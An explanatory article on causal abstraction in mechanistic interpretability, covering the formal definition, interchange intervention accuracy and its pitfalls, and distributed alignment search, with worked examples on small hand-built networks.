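# Causal abstraction: testing whether a high-level algorithm faithfully describes a neural network

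## What it means for an algorithm to describe a network faithfully

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a neural network computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into something a person can follow. The mathematics came from causal inference, where researchers wanted to relate two descriptions of one system at different levels of detail, such as the motions of gas molecules and the temperature of the gas. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues later adapted the theory to neural networks, where an experimenter can read and overwrite any internal value.

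Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that if we have a trained network's weights, we already know all the low-level causal facts about it, such as which numbers are multiplied together and what the network outputs. Those facts don't amount to understanding. It is often easy to write down a candidate algorithm, but hard to tell whether the network really works that way or whether the algorithm is what they call a "just-so" story, with no connection to the network's internals.

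Matching a network's outputs is not enough to show that an algorithm describes the network faithfully. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, borrow a task from psychology that shows why. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose the objects are 0s and 1s. One algorithm compares the first two symbols, compares the last two, and checks whether the results are the same. Another compares the first symbol with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether those results are the same. Both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all sixteen inputs. A network that performs the task perfectly is therefore consistent with either algorithm.

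Some popular explanation methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input, gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically, even if they differ inside. Its creators present this as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues take it to mean that the method alone reveals nothing about the causal structure between input and output.

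### Two causal models and a translation

To compare a network with an algorithm, causal abstraction first represents both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the network, or low-level model, each neuron is a variable, and its rule applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer. In the algorithm, or high-level model, the variables are the quantities a programmer would name. For the same/different task, these are four inputs $A_1,\dots,A_4$, two intermediate variables $B_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $B_2$ (whether the second pair matches), and the answer $C$, which is 1 when $B_1 = B_2$.

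An intervention overrides a variable's rule. The simplest kind fixes the variable to a chosen value. If we fix $B_2$ to 1, it no longer depends on $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the variables downstream of it are recomputed by their usual rules.

The remaining ingredient is an alignment, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and a map from that group's activations to the variable's values. Some neurons may belong to no group and so have no counterpart in the algorithm. The map may also be partial, so that some activation patterns have no translation. The groups and maps determine two translations: $\tau$, which turns a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm, and $\omega$, which turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

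Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the network under intervention $i$. The core condition is then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first, applies it to the algorithm, and runs that. Both routes must end in the same place. If the only interventions are choices of input, and one looks only at the answers, the condition shrinks to "same outputs". All its extra force comes from reaching inside.

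### How the definition tightened

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version of the condition, called an exact transformation. Its models are probabilistic, so $\tau$ must map the distribution of low-level states under an intervention to the distribution of high-level states under the matching intervention.

Total cholesterol is an example of a high-level variable that fails to describe a lower-level system faithfully. Researchers once thought it caused heart disease and ran diet trials, which gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on risk, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. Because raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, no exact transformation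 leads from the model with separate LDL and HDL variables to the model with only their total.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two restrictions on $\omega$. First, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the algorithm would include interventions that nobody could carry out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order, so if one intervention adds to another, its translation must add to the other's translation. Without this second restriction, a low-level system with no intervention could correspond to a high-level system with one. They also warn that exactness depends on which interventions are allowed. Their own examples stop being exact when the set of interventions is enlarged.

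That freedom is a large loophole, because it lets two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and each model always runs in a single context (a setting of the outside factors). Mapping every state of one model to the one state that the other reaches then gives an exact transformation, and this works in both directions. The paper's first fix, the *uniform transformation*, requires the models to match under every probability distribution over contexts, so nobody can hide a difference by choosing a convenient distribution.

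But $\omega$ is still a free choice, which allows models with different causal structures to count as uniform transformations of each other. Suppose that $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are unconnected in another. If the first model allows only "set $X_1$" and the second allows only "set both to the same value", $\omega$ can pair these interventions, and the models count as uniform transformations even though only the first has a causal link between the variables. Beckers and Halpern respond by making $\tau$ determine $\omega$. A low-level intervention translates to a high-level one only if the states compatible with the first map exactly onto the states compatible with the second. They also require $\tau$ to reach every high-level state, which excludes high-level models with extra machinery that corresponds to nothing in the low-level model. They call the result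 a *τ-abstraction*.

A *strong* τ-abstraction also requires every possible intervention on the high-level model to have a low-level counterpart, not just those on a chosen list. This excludes some reasonable descriptions. For example, a high-level model of a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels might record how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. One can set both counts together, but no operation on pixels corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other free. This description is a τ-abstraction but not a strong one, and Beckers and Halpern see uses for the weaker notion in such cases.

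*Constructive abstraction* is the last step, and the one that interpretability researchers adopted. It is a strong abstraction in which the high-level variables correspond to non-overlapping groups of low-level variables, as in the alignments above. It is unclear how much this requirement excludes beyond the previous step. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, roughly, strong abstraction already implies constructive abstraction, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) revisits this conjecture.

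For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities, because a network is deterministic given its input. They also allow partial maps, which Beckers and Halpern did not, and this change matters a good deal.

### Swapping activations in a network small enough to check by hand

Which interventions should one try? Neurons take real values, so the possibilities are endless, and most of them would put the network in states that no input ever produces. The standard choice is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Run the model on a *source* input and record the values of some internal variables. Then run it on a *base* input with those variables fixed to the recorded values. Do the same to the algorithm with the matching variables, and compare the answers. (The share of such swaps on which they agree is the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy.)

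Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for the same/different task on which one can do all this with pencil and paper. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

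If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0; if not, one of them is 1. The same goes for $h_3$ and $h_4$ and the second pair. Let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$. The second hidden layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output unit combines these four with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,p-0.99\,q\big).$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

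| First pair | Second pair | $p$ | $q$ | Output $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The weights are −0.99 rather than −1 so that the output is slightly positive when exactly one pair differs. With −1, the output would be 0 on every input, since $|p-q|$ never exceeds $p+q$. Readers who look up the example may find the last two weights given as +0.99. That can't be right, because the input (1,0,1,0) would then give 1.98, which means "no", when the correct answer is "yes". Geiger and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network also subtracts both terms.

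The alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with units of the network:

- $A_1,\dots,A_4$ correspond to the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$.
- $B_1$ corresponds to $\{h_1,h_2\}$, with value 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.
- $B_2$ corresponds to $\{h_3,h_4\}$, read the same way.
- $C$ corresponds to $y$, with value 1 ("yes") if $y\le 0$.

The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing.

In one example, the base input is (0,0,1,1) and the source input is (1,0,1,1). On the base, both pairs match, all four units in the first hidden layer are 0, and the network outputs 0, "yes". On the source, $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. We copy these two values into the base run and leave $h_3$ and $h_4$ at 0. Then $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the output is $1-0.99=0.01$, a "no". In the algorithm, the same swap sets $B_1$ to its source value, 0, while $B_2$ keeps its base value, 1. Because $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ, $C=0$,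 which means "no", the same answer as the network's.

A swap can produce a "no" even when the base and the source each give "yes" on their own. Neither pair in the source (1,0,1,0) matches, so its answer is "yes", like the base's. When $h_1$ and $h_2$ from this source replace those in the same base, the output is again 0.01, a "no", as the algorithm predicts. This answers the objection that the earlier swap, whose source gives "no" by itself, just carried over the source's answer.

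We don't need to try every swap in this network, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on $p$ and $q$, and a pair of hidden units copied from any real input sums to 0 or 1. Every interchange intervention on these groups therefore corresponds to one of the four rows of the table, and the algorithm gives the right answer in each.

The rival algorithm, which compares the first symbol with the third, does not describe the network faithfully. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both leave every hidden unit at 0, but the first and third symbols match in the first input and differ in the second, so no map from the hidden units to the rival's intermediate variable can be right on both. Geiger and colleagues note that, in general, an abstraction doesn't hold if the alignment would need to translate one activation pattern in two different ways.

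Their own version of the example uses three shapes in place of 0 and 1, each encoded by two input neurons with random values. This gives 81 inputs, 81² swaps from a single source and 81³ from two sources at once, and they supply code that verifies the match. Both networks are hand-built. When they train a network on the task, the algorithm isn't visible in the weights and appears only after they rotate the hidden layer into new coordinates.

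### When the definition holds over too narrow a range

The small network also shows why the maps have to be partial. An intervention can set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, but no input can, since $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ are never both positive. The two units are then equal, so by the rule above the first pair "matches". If the second pair matches as well, the algorithm predicts "yes", but now $p=2$ and the network outputs 0.02, which means "no". The abstraction holds only because the map is undefined on such patterns. Geiger, Harding and Icard state that constructive abstraction concerns what happens in the model on its input space.

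A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that a match over a restricted range of inputs can support a false conclusion. In its low-level model, the output $X_5$ depends on the input $X_1$ through $X_3$, and the second input, $X_2$, has no influence on the output. The high-level model is a chain, $Y_1\to Y_2\to Y_3$. The post maps $Y_1$ to $X_2$, the irrelevant input, and $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ to $X_3$ and $X_5$. If the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), the core condition holds. For instance, if $Y_2$ and $X_3$ are set to 1 on the input (0,0), both models output 1. But the conclusion that $X_2$ drives the output fails on the input (1,0), where the chain predicts 0 and the real output is 1.

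The example is correct, but it seems to prove slightly less than intended. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same value on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), so the definition can't tell them apart. The false impression that it picks out $X_2$ as the cause comes from the label on the map. If we also allow an intervention that sets $X_2$ to 1 while $X_1$ stays at 0, the bad alignment fails, because the output stays at 0 where the chain predicts 1.

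One commenter under the post proposed attaching the condition $x_1=x_2$ to the high-level model, arguing that explanations of typical behaviour are worth having even if they break on contrived inputs. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. That seems right as far as it goes, because a test that always changes both inputs together can't show which one carries the signal in the low-level model. Another commenter gave a general recipe for constructing a network that fits an abstraction on any given finite set of inputs but departs from it on the next input.

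Beckers and Halpern, two of the theory's founders, used two unrelated models to make the same point in extreme form. With few interventions or few contexts, the high-level model has to match very little. A network with sixteen inputs can be tested exhaustively, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that a method that searches for a variable inside a network may therefore find something that plays the variable's role only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search. They keep the definition anyway, as a minimal account of what it is to implement an algorithm, and deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. On their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs nobody has tried. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete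 unless it specifies the inputs and interventions it covers.

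## Scoring the match between network and algorithm

Researchers can't try every swap in a trained language model, so they sample swaps and measure how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This proportion is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

### Running the test

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The researcher first writes a candidate algorithm, such as one that computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$. The researcher then guesses where the network stores $x+y$, for example in one layer's activations at one position in the input.

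Suppose the base input is (1,2,3) and the source input is (4,5,6). In the algorithm, the swap replaces 1+2 with 4+5 and keeps the 3, so the predicted answer is 12. The researcher then makes the same swap at the chosen site in the network. An output of 12 counts as a success. An output of 6 would suggest that the site has no effect on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that it carries $z$ along with the sum. The researcher repeats this for many pairs and averages the results.

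The experimenter has to specify in advance only which neurons make up the site and how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's, not how the activations encode the sum. Whatever pattern the source input produces at the site then represents the value that the algorithm computes on that input.

In the notation of the core condition, with $\mathrm{Out}$ picking out the answer and $P$ the distribution from which the swaps come,

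$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Out}(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)))=\mathrm{Out}(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

Exact abstraction either holds or doesn't, and a trained network will almost never satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version, approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a function that compares the translated network state with the algorithm's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that reduces the comparisons to one number. IIA is the case in which the function checks whether the answers match, the interventions are swaps, and the statistic is the mean. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt had earlier used the largest distance instead of an average, so a single intervention with a large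 mismatch gives a poor score.

IIA is also more lenient than the core condition because it compares only answers rather than every variable. A score of 100% therefore doesn't establish constructive abstraction for an algorithm with several intermediate variables.

### Points for doing nothing

A site that has no effect on the output can still score well. Swapping its value leaves the network's base answer unchanged, which counts as correct whenever the matching swap in the algorithm also leaves the algorithm's output unchanged. How often that happens depends on the algorithm and the inputs. The figures below assume that the base and source inputs are drawn independently and uniformly, and that the network solves the task.

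| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Swaps that should change the answer | Score of a site with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | $x+y$ | 93% | 7% |
| Same/different, 0s and 1s | $B_1$ | 50% | 50% |
| Same/different, three shapes | $B_1$ | 44% | 56% |
| ($A$ and $B$) or $C$ | $A$ | 12.5% | 87.5% |

In the last row, swapping $A$ changes the algorithm's output only if the two inputs differ in $A$, $B$ is true and $C$ is false. An IIA of 85% would be strong evidence in the first row, but in the last row it would be lower than the score from making no swap at all.

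If $q$ is the share of swaps that should change the answer, then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=(1-q)\,a_{\text{same}}+q\,a_{\text{change}},$$

where $a_{\text{same}}$ and $a_{\text{change}}$ are the success rates on the two kinds of swap. A site with no effect has $a_{\text{same}}=1$ and $a_{\text{change}}=0$. Reporting $q$ and $a_{\text{change}}$ next to the total would remove most of the ambiguity. It wouldn't remove all of it, because a researcher who searches many sites, or many ways of reading one site, will report the best result, and a flexible enough search can produce high scores even on untrained networks.

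### The language inference experiment of 2021

The first large application was to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Geiger and colleagues used a dataset of templated sentences containing quantifiers, negations and modifiers. One example pairs the premise "every silly professor sells not every book" with the hypothesis "every silly professor sells not every chair", and the correct label is neutral.

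A tree-structured algorithm generated the labels. It works out how each word in the premise relates to its counterpart in the hypothesis, then combines these relations into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. This algorithm gave the researchers a candidate explanation of how any network that does well on the task works. In the example above, suppose the swap replaces the object relation with one from a source pair whose object phrases are identical. The algorithm then treats the two sentences as matching in every part, so its answer changes from neutral to entailment.

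They trained two networks on the hardest version of the dataset. BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned, reached 88.5% on the test set. The other network was a BiLSTM, an older design that reads the text in both directions, trained from scratch. It scored over 99% on its training data but 46.3% on the test set. BERT without fine-tuning was a further baseline.

Testing every location in the network was infeasible, so for each phrase in the tree they searched only the layers above a few relevant words and, in BERT, above two special marker tokens. At each location they ran swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly, a million swaps in all.

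They reported how often swaps that change the label succeeded at each location, but their main score came from a graph in which each point was an example and two examples were joined if the swap succeeded in both directions. The algorithm abstracts the network exactly on any clique, a set of examples in which every pair is joined. The score was the size of the largest clique that contained at least one "impactful" pair, for which the swap should change the label. This excludes locations with no effect, but it is a weak requirement because one impactful pair is enough, and the other pairs in the clique may call for no change.

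For almost every phrase in the tree, BERT had a clique covering a substantial part of the 1,000 examples, while the BiLSTM's cliques were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best site in BERT was in the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity off the activations, detected the same relation at nearly every location tested. Only a few of those locations affected the answer as the algorithm specifies, so the network held most of the information the probes detected without using it in that way.

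The comparison between networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the BiLSTM hadn't learned the task, so there was little reason to expect it to implement the algorithm. The experiment tested one phrase at a time, each with its own site and clique, so it doesn't show that BERT runs the whole tree on any single example.

Swapping one unit at a time can miss large errors. Suppose each of a network's five units computes whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority result. In a false account of this network, two units check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", one checks both, and the output is "yes" if at least four checks pass. Swapping any one unit leaves both the network and the false account at the base's answer, so the account passes every single-unit test. But if the base is 7, the source is 3, and both "at least 5" units are swapped together, the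 account predicts "no" while the network still outputs "yes" because three of its five units are unchanged. Later versions of the method allow several swaps at once.

### Looking behind the average

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reuse the 2021 graph for diagnosis. They keep the inputs that the network gets right, find a candidate site, and look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable. Then they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the boundary is real.

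Their first test used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned to evaluate a formula of the form ($A$ and $B$) or $C$. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis that included only the final answer and no intermediate steps, and found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78, compared with about 0.53 for a site that would have no effect. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, "$A$ and $B$" was false, so the answer was $C$, and a site that holds only $C$ passes on those inputs. The formula implies that such a site should score about 0.81 over all inputs, close to the observed 0.78. When they added "$A$ and $B$" as a variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and distinguished it from the equivalent "($A$ or $C$) and ($B$ or $C$)".

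Two further cases used larger models:

- **Entity binding.** Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to recall who did what from a list of ten groups, and the hypothesis was that it looks up the queried group by position. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis held for positions at the start and end of the list and failed in the middle. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out inputs on which IIA was 98%.
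- **Factual recall.** A subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3%. The well-behaved groups consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a site with no effect would also pass. The second group in the logic task has the same problem, because "$A$ and $B$" and the answer are both always true. In the entity task, most swaps between different positions should change the answer, so a high score there is evidence of a match. Li and colleagues do interpret the language result as a failure of the subspace, but the 98% would be misleading on its own.

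Sampling is a separate problem. Researchers tend to watch a score as it comes in, stop when it looks convincing, or go hunting for failures, and ordinary error bars are not valid for any of this. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces them with confidence sequences: intervals for every sample size at once, which all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. One can then stop at any point. To allow a search for failures, the method draws each swap from a mixture

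$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t,$$

where $\Pi$ is the declared distribution of swaps and $\tilde q_t$ favours suspected weak spots. It then multiplies each result by $\Pi/q_t$, which undoes the bias and never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$.

On a small digit-recognition network, Asiaee compared the original with simplified versions that kept up to 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original 69% of the time, and none could be certified at 90%. At a 10% chance, the same version scored 99%, and 64 runs were enough to certify it at 90% (a cruder type of interval needed 1,141). The explanation itself had not changed, so presumably the score rose because milder swaps disturb fewer predictions. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 attention heads helps the model work out who receives a drink in a sentence about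 Mary and John. Certifying that this circuit restores at least 95% of the behaviour took 357 runs. Deliberately seeking failures did not speed up certification, and in one case it doubled the number of runs. Asiaee says the guarantee covers the estimate, not whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

IIA can miss flaws in an explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty metrics on ten systems with known high-level explanations, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a microprocessor and a small transformer. For each system they also built deliberately wrong explanations. In six further experiments, each with one subtle flaw, IIA detected two of the flaws. Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It compares the algorithm's variables directly,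 samples a wider range of interventions, and adds noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without the added noise, it missed two flaws.

A metric can be expected to do well on tests designed alongside it, but the failures of IIA are still informative. The noise step can penalize a correct algorithm. In the hand-built same/different network, the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm but carries the result forward, so noise there would change the output and worsen the algorithm's score, even though the algorithm is correct by the definition. The noise step suits a claim that the rest of a network is irrelevant, which is stronger than a claim of abstraction. The metric also needs an explicit map between activations and values. Méloux and colleagues built theirs by hand, which is rarely possible for a trained language model.

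### One vocabulary, different verdicts

Geiger and colleagues claim in the 2025 paper that causal abstraction can serve as a common language for interpretability, and they translate a long list of methods into it:

- Activation patching is the interchange intervention itself, and path patching nests one such swap inside another. Path patching works out what a receiving component would compute if only a chosen sender had its source value, and then inserts that result into the base run.
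- Ablation, which knocks out a component by zeroing or scrambling it, corresponds to a three-variable algorithm with an input, an on/off switch and an output. The abstraction holds if turning the switch on damages the behaviour as predicted.
- Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether performance survives. It fits the same three-variable form.
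- Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as a large set of rarely active features, are a change of coordinates. The translation would be exact if the autoencoder reconstructed the activations perfectly, which in practice never happens.

The translations work, but some are not very informative, because a model with an on/off switch can represent almost any before-and-after experiment. For causal scrubbing, such a model leaves out the hypothesis under test, which is used only to choose the replacement inputs. Methods written in the same notation can also still disagree. The table compares three of them on hypotheses that are all wrong or incomplete. The third, locally consistent abstraction, learns a map for each variable and checks the algorithm one step at a time, without following effects through to the output.

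| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component just holds the entire input | fails | passes | fails |
| The algorithm has invented steps that never affect its output | passes | passes | fails |
| The network averages two copies of a circuit, and the algorithm mentions one | fails | fails | often passes |

The first hypothesis passes causal scrubbing because it treats no two inputs as equivalent, which leaves nothing to replace. The second passes any test based only on outputs. In the third, each step of the algorithm is accurate but incomplete, and swapping one copy moves the output only halfway.

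Causal scrubbing can also be the strictest of the three. Suppose the output depends on two components, and the second depends on both the first component and the input. Ordinary swaps can then mix at most two inputs in the output, one through each component. Scrubbing treats the three paths from input to output separately, so it can mix three inputs. But because it compares average performance, errors in opposite directions can cancel.

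All three hypotheses in the table fail the full definition, which requires checking every variable and intervention. The common language provides a standard for identifying what each shortcut omits, but passing under one method does not imply passing under another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of interpretability for AI safety, names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. It proposes judging explanations on five dimensions: whether the method credits the right components, whether those components really cause the behaviour, completeness, stability and usefulness to people. Swaps appear among the methods for the first two. The theory of causal abstraction gets a short entry in the appendix, so the test seems to be more widely used than the mathematics behind it. The review also lists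 missing baselines among the field's common faults and recommends comparing the components a researcher has identified with random sets of the same size.

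## Distributed alignment search: learning where a variable is represented

Swapping whole neurons assumes that each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. A network may instead spread each variable across a whole layer, so that every neuron carries part of several variables. Swapping neurons then changes parts of several variables at once, and a correct algorithm can fail the test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to address this problem. DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in a layer's activations that one can swap separately.

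### A correct algorithm that fails under neuron swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\quad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,\quad o=h_1+h_2-1.8.$$

An output above 0 means "true".

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $o$ | Answer |
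|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0,1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1,0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1,1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and outputs "true" if both are true. Suppose we align $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$, and take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. In the algorithm, replacing $V_1$ with its source value makes it true, and $V_2$ is already true, so the predicted answer is "true". In the network, combining $h_1$ from the source with $h_2$ from the base gives $0.60+0.94-1.80=-0.26$, which means "false". The swap fails because $h_2$ also depends on the first input, and its base value was computed with that input at 0.

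Undoing the rotation before the swap fixes this. The new coordinates are

$$y_1=h_1\cos 20^\circ+h_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad y_2=-h_1\sin 20^\circ+h_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

which work out to exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping $y_1$ turns (0,1) into (1,1). Rotating back gives $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=1.28$, and the output is 0.08, "true", as the algorithm predicts.

The original fault barely lowers the average score. Of the 32 possible swaps (sixteen ordered pairs of inputs for each neuron), only two fail, so the neuron-based alignment has an IIA of 94%, compared with 75% for a site with no effect. With the rotation, all 32 swaps succeed.

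### The search, step by step

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen site.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back, insert it into the base run, and let the network finish.
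5. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.
6. Adjust $R$ to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights frozen.

Let $P_1$ keep the $k$ chosen coordinates and set the others to zero, and let $P_0$ do the reverse. The activations that go back into the network are then

$$h'=R^{-1}\big(P_0Rh_b+P_1Rh_s\big).$$

If $a_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's answer after its swap, and $p_R$ is the probability that the network gives to an answer after its own, the loss is

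$$\mathcal{J}(R)=-\sum_{b,s}\log p_R(a_{b,s}\mid b,s).$$

The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the answers the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source input.

Before the search starts, the researcher must still specify the algorithm, how its inputs and outputs correspond to the network's, which layer and token position to examine, and how many coordinates to give each variable. The training pairs must also differ in the variable of interest. DAS then finds the directions, which is the hardest part to do by hand. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every choice of 16 neurons from a layer of 32 would take about $6\times10^8$ seconds, or 19 years, whereas their learned search took 502 seconds.

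The size of the rotation matrix also limits the method. A full rotation of 512 coordinates has about 260,000 entries, and rotating BERT's activations for an entire sentence at once would need 15.4 billion. Later versions usually learn only the $k$ directions they swap, which takes about a thousand numbers for two directions out of 512.

DAS takes its loss from an earlier method, interchange intervention training, which changes the network instead of searching for an alignment. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) fix the alignment and update the network's weights until its swaps match the algorithm. Their example is another AND network, which answers all four inputs correctly but fails 6 of the 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. After a single update, all 32 succeed. They prove that a loss of zero guarantees abstraction, although the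 loss in this example was still above zero when IIA reached 100%. A high score after this training shows that the researchers succeeded in building the algorithm's structure into the network. DAS doesn't change the weights, so its scores are evidence about the network as it was already trained, provided that the search isn't flexible enough to produce high scores by itself.

### Translate first, then group

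Rotated variables don't fit the definition of constructive abstraction as it stands, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ both depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$, so their groups of neurons overlap. In the 2025 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first rewrite the network in new variables using an invertible map, which they call a bijective translation. Because the map is invertible, the rewritten network is equivalent to the original. They then apply the usual definition to the rewritten network, grouping the new variables instead of the neurons.

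The theory also needs a broader notion of intervention. Fixing a neuron discards whatever it would have computed, but fixing $y_1$ while leaving $y_2$ alone changes both neurons by amounts that depend on their original values. Similarly, setting the tens digit of a number to 4 turns 73 into 43 and 218 into 248. The result depends on the original number, yet the tens digit still behaves like a separate variable.

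Geiger and colleagues identify two properties that make such operations behave like ordinary interventions. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must give the same result as the second setting alone. Setting digits and setting rotated coordinates satisfy both properties. Flipping a bit violates the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

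A positive DAS result therefore means that the algorithm abstracts the network under some rotation of the network's activations. The theory allows any invertible translation, but researchers choose to consider only rotations. This choice assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces (directions or planes) of their activations. A wider class of translations gives every algorithm, right or wrong, more ways to fit the network, so a claim of abstraction should name the class as well as the algorithm.

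### The founding experiments

The first test of DAS in 2023 used the same/different task, this time with a trained network. Each object was a random vector, and the network reached 100% accuracy on vectors it had never seen. Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task. One computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the first pair, and the last just stores the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. These are the IIA scores in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50:

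| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Brute-force search over neurons | Neuron-based alignment nearest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

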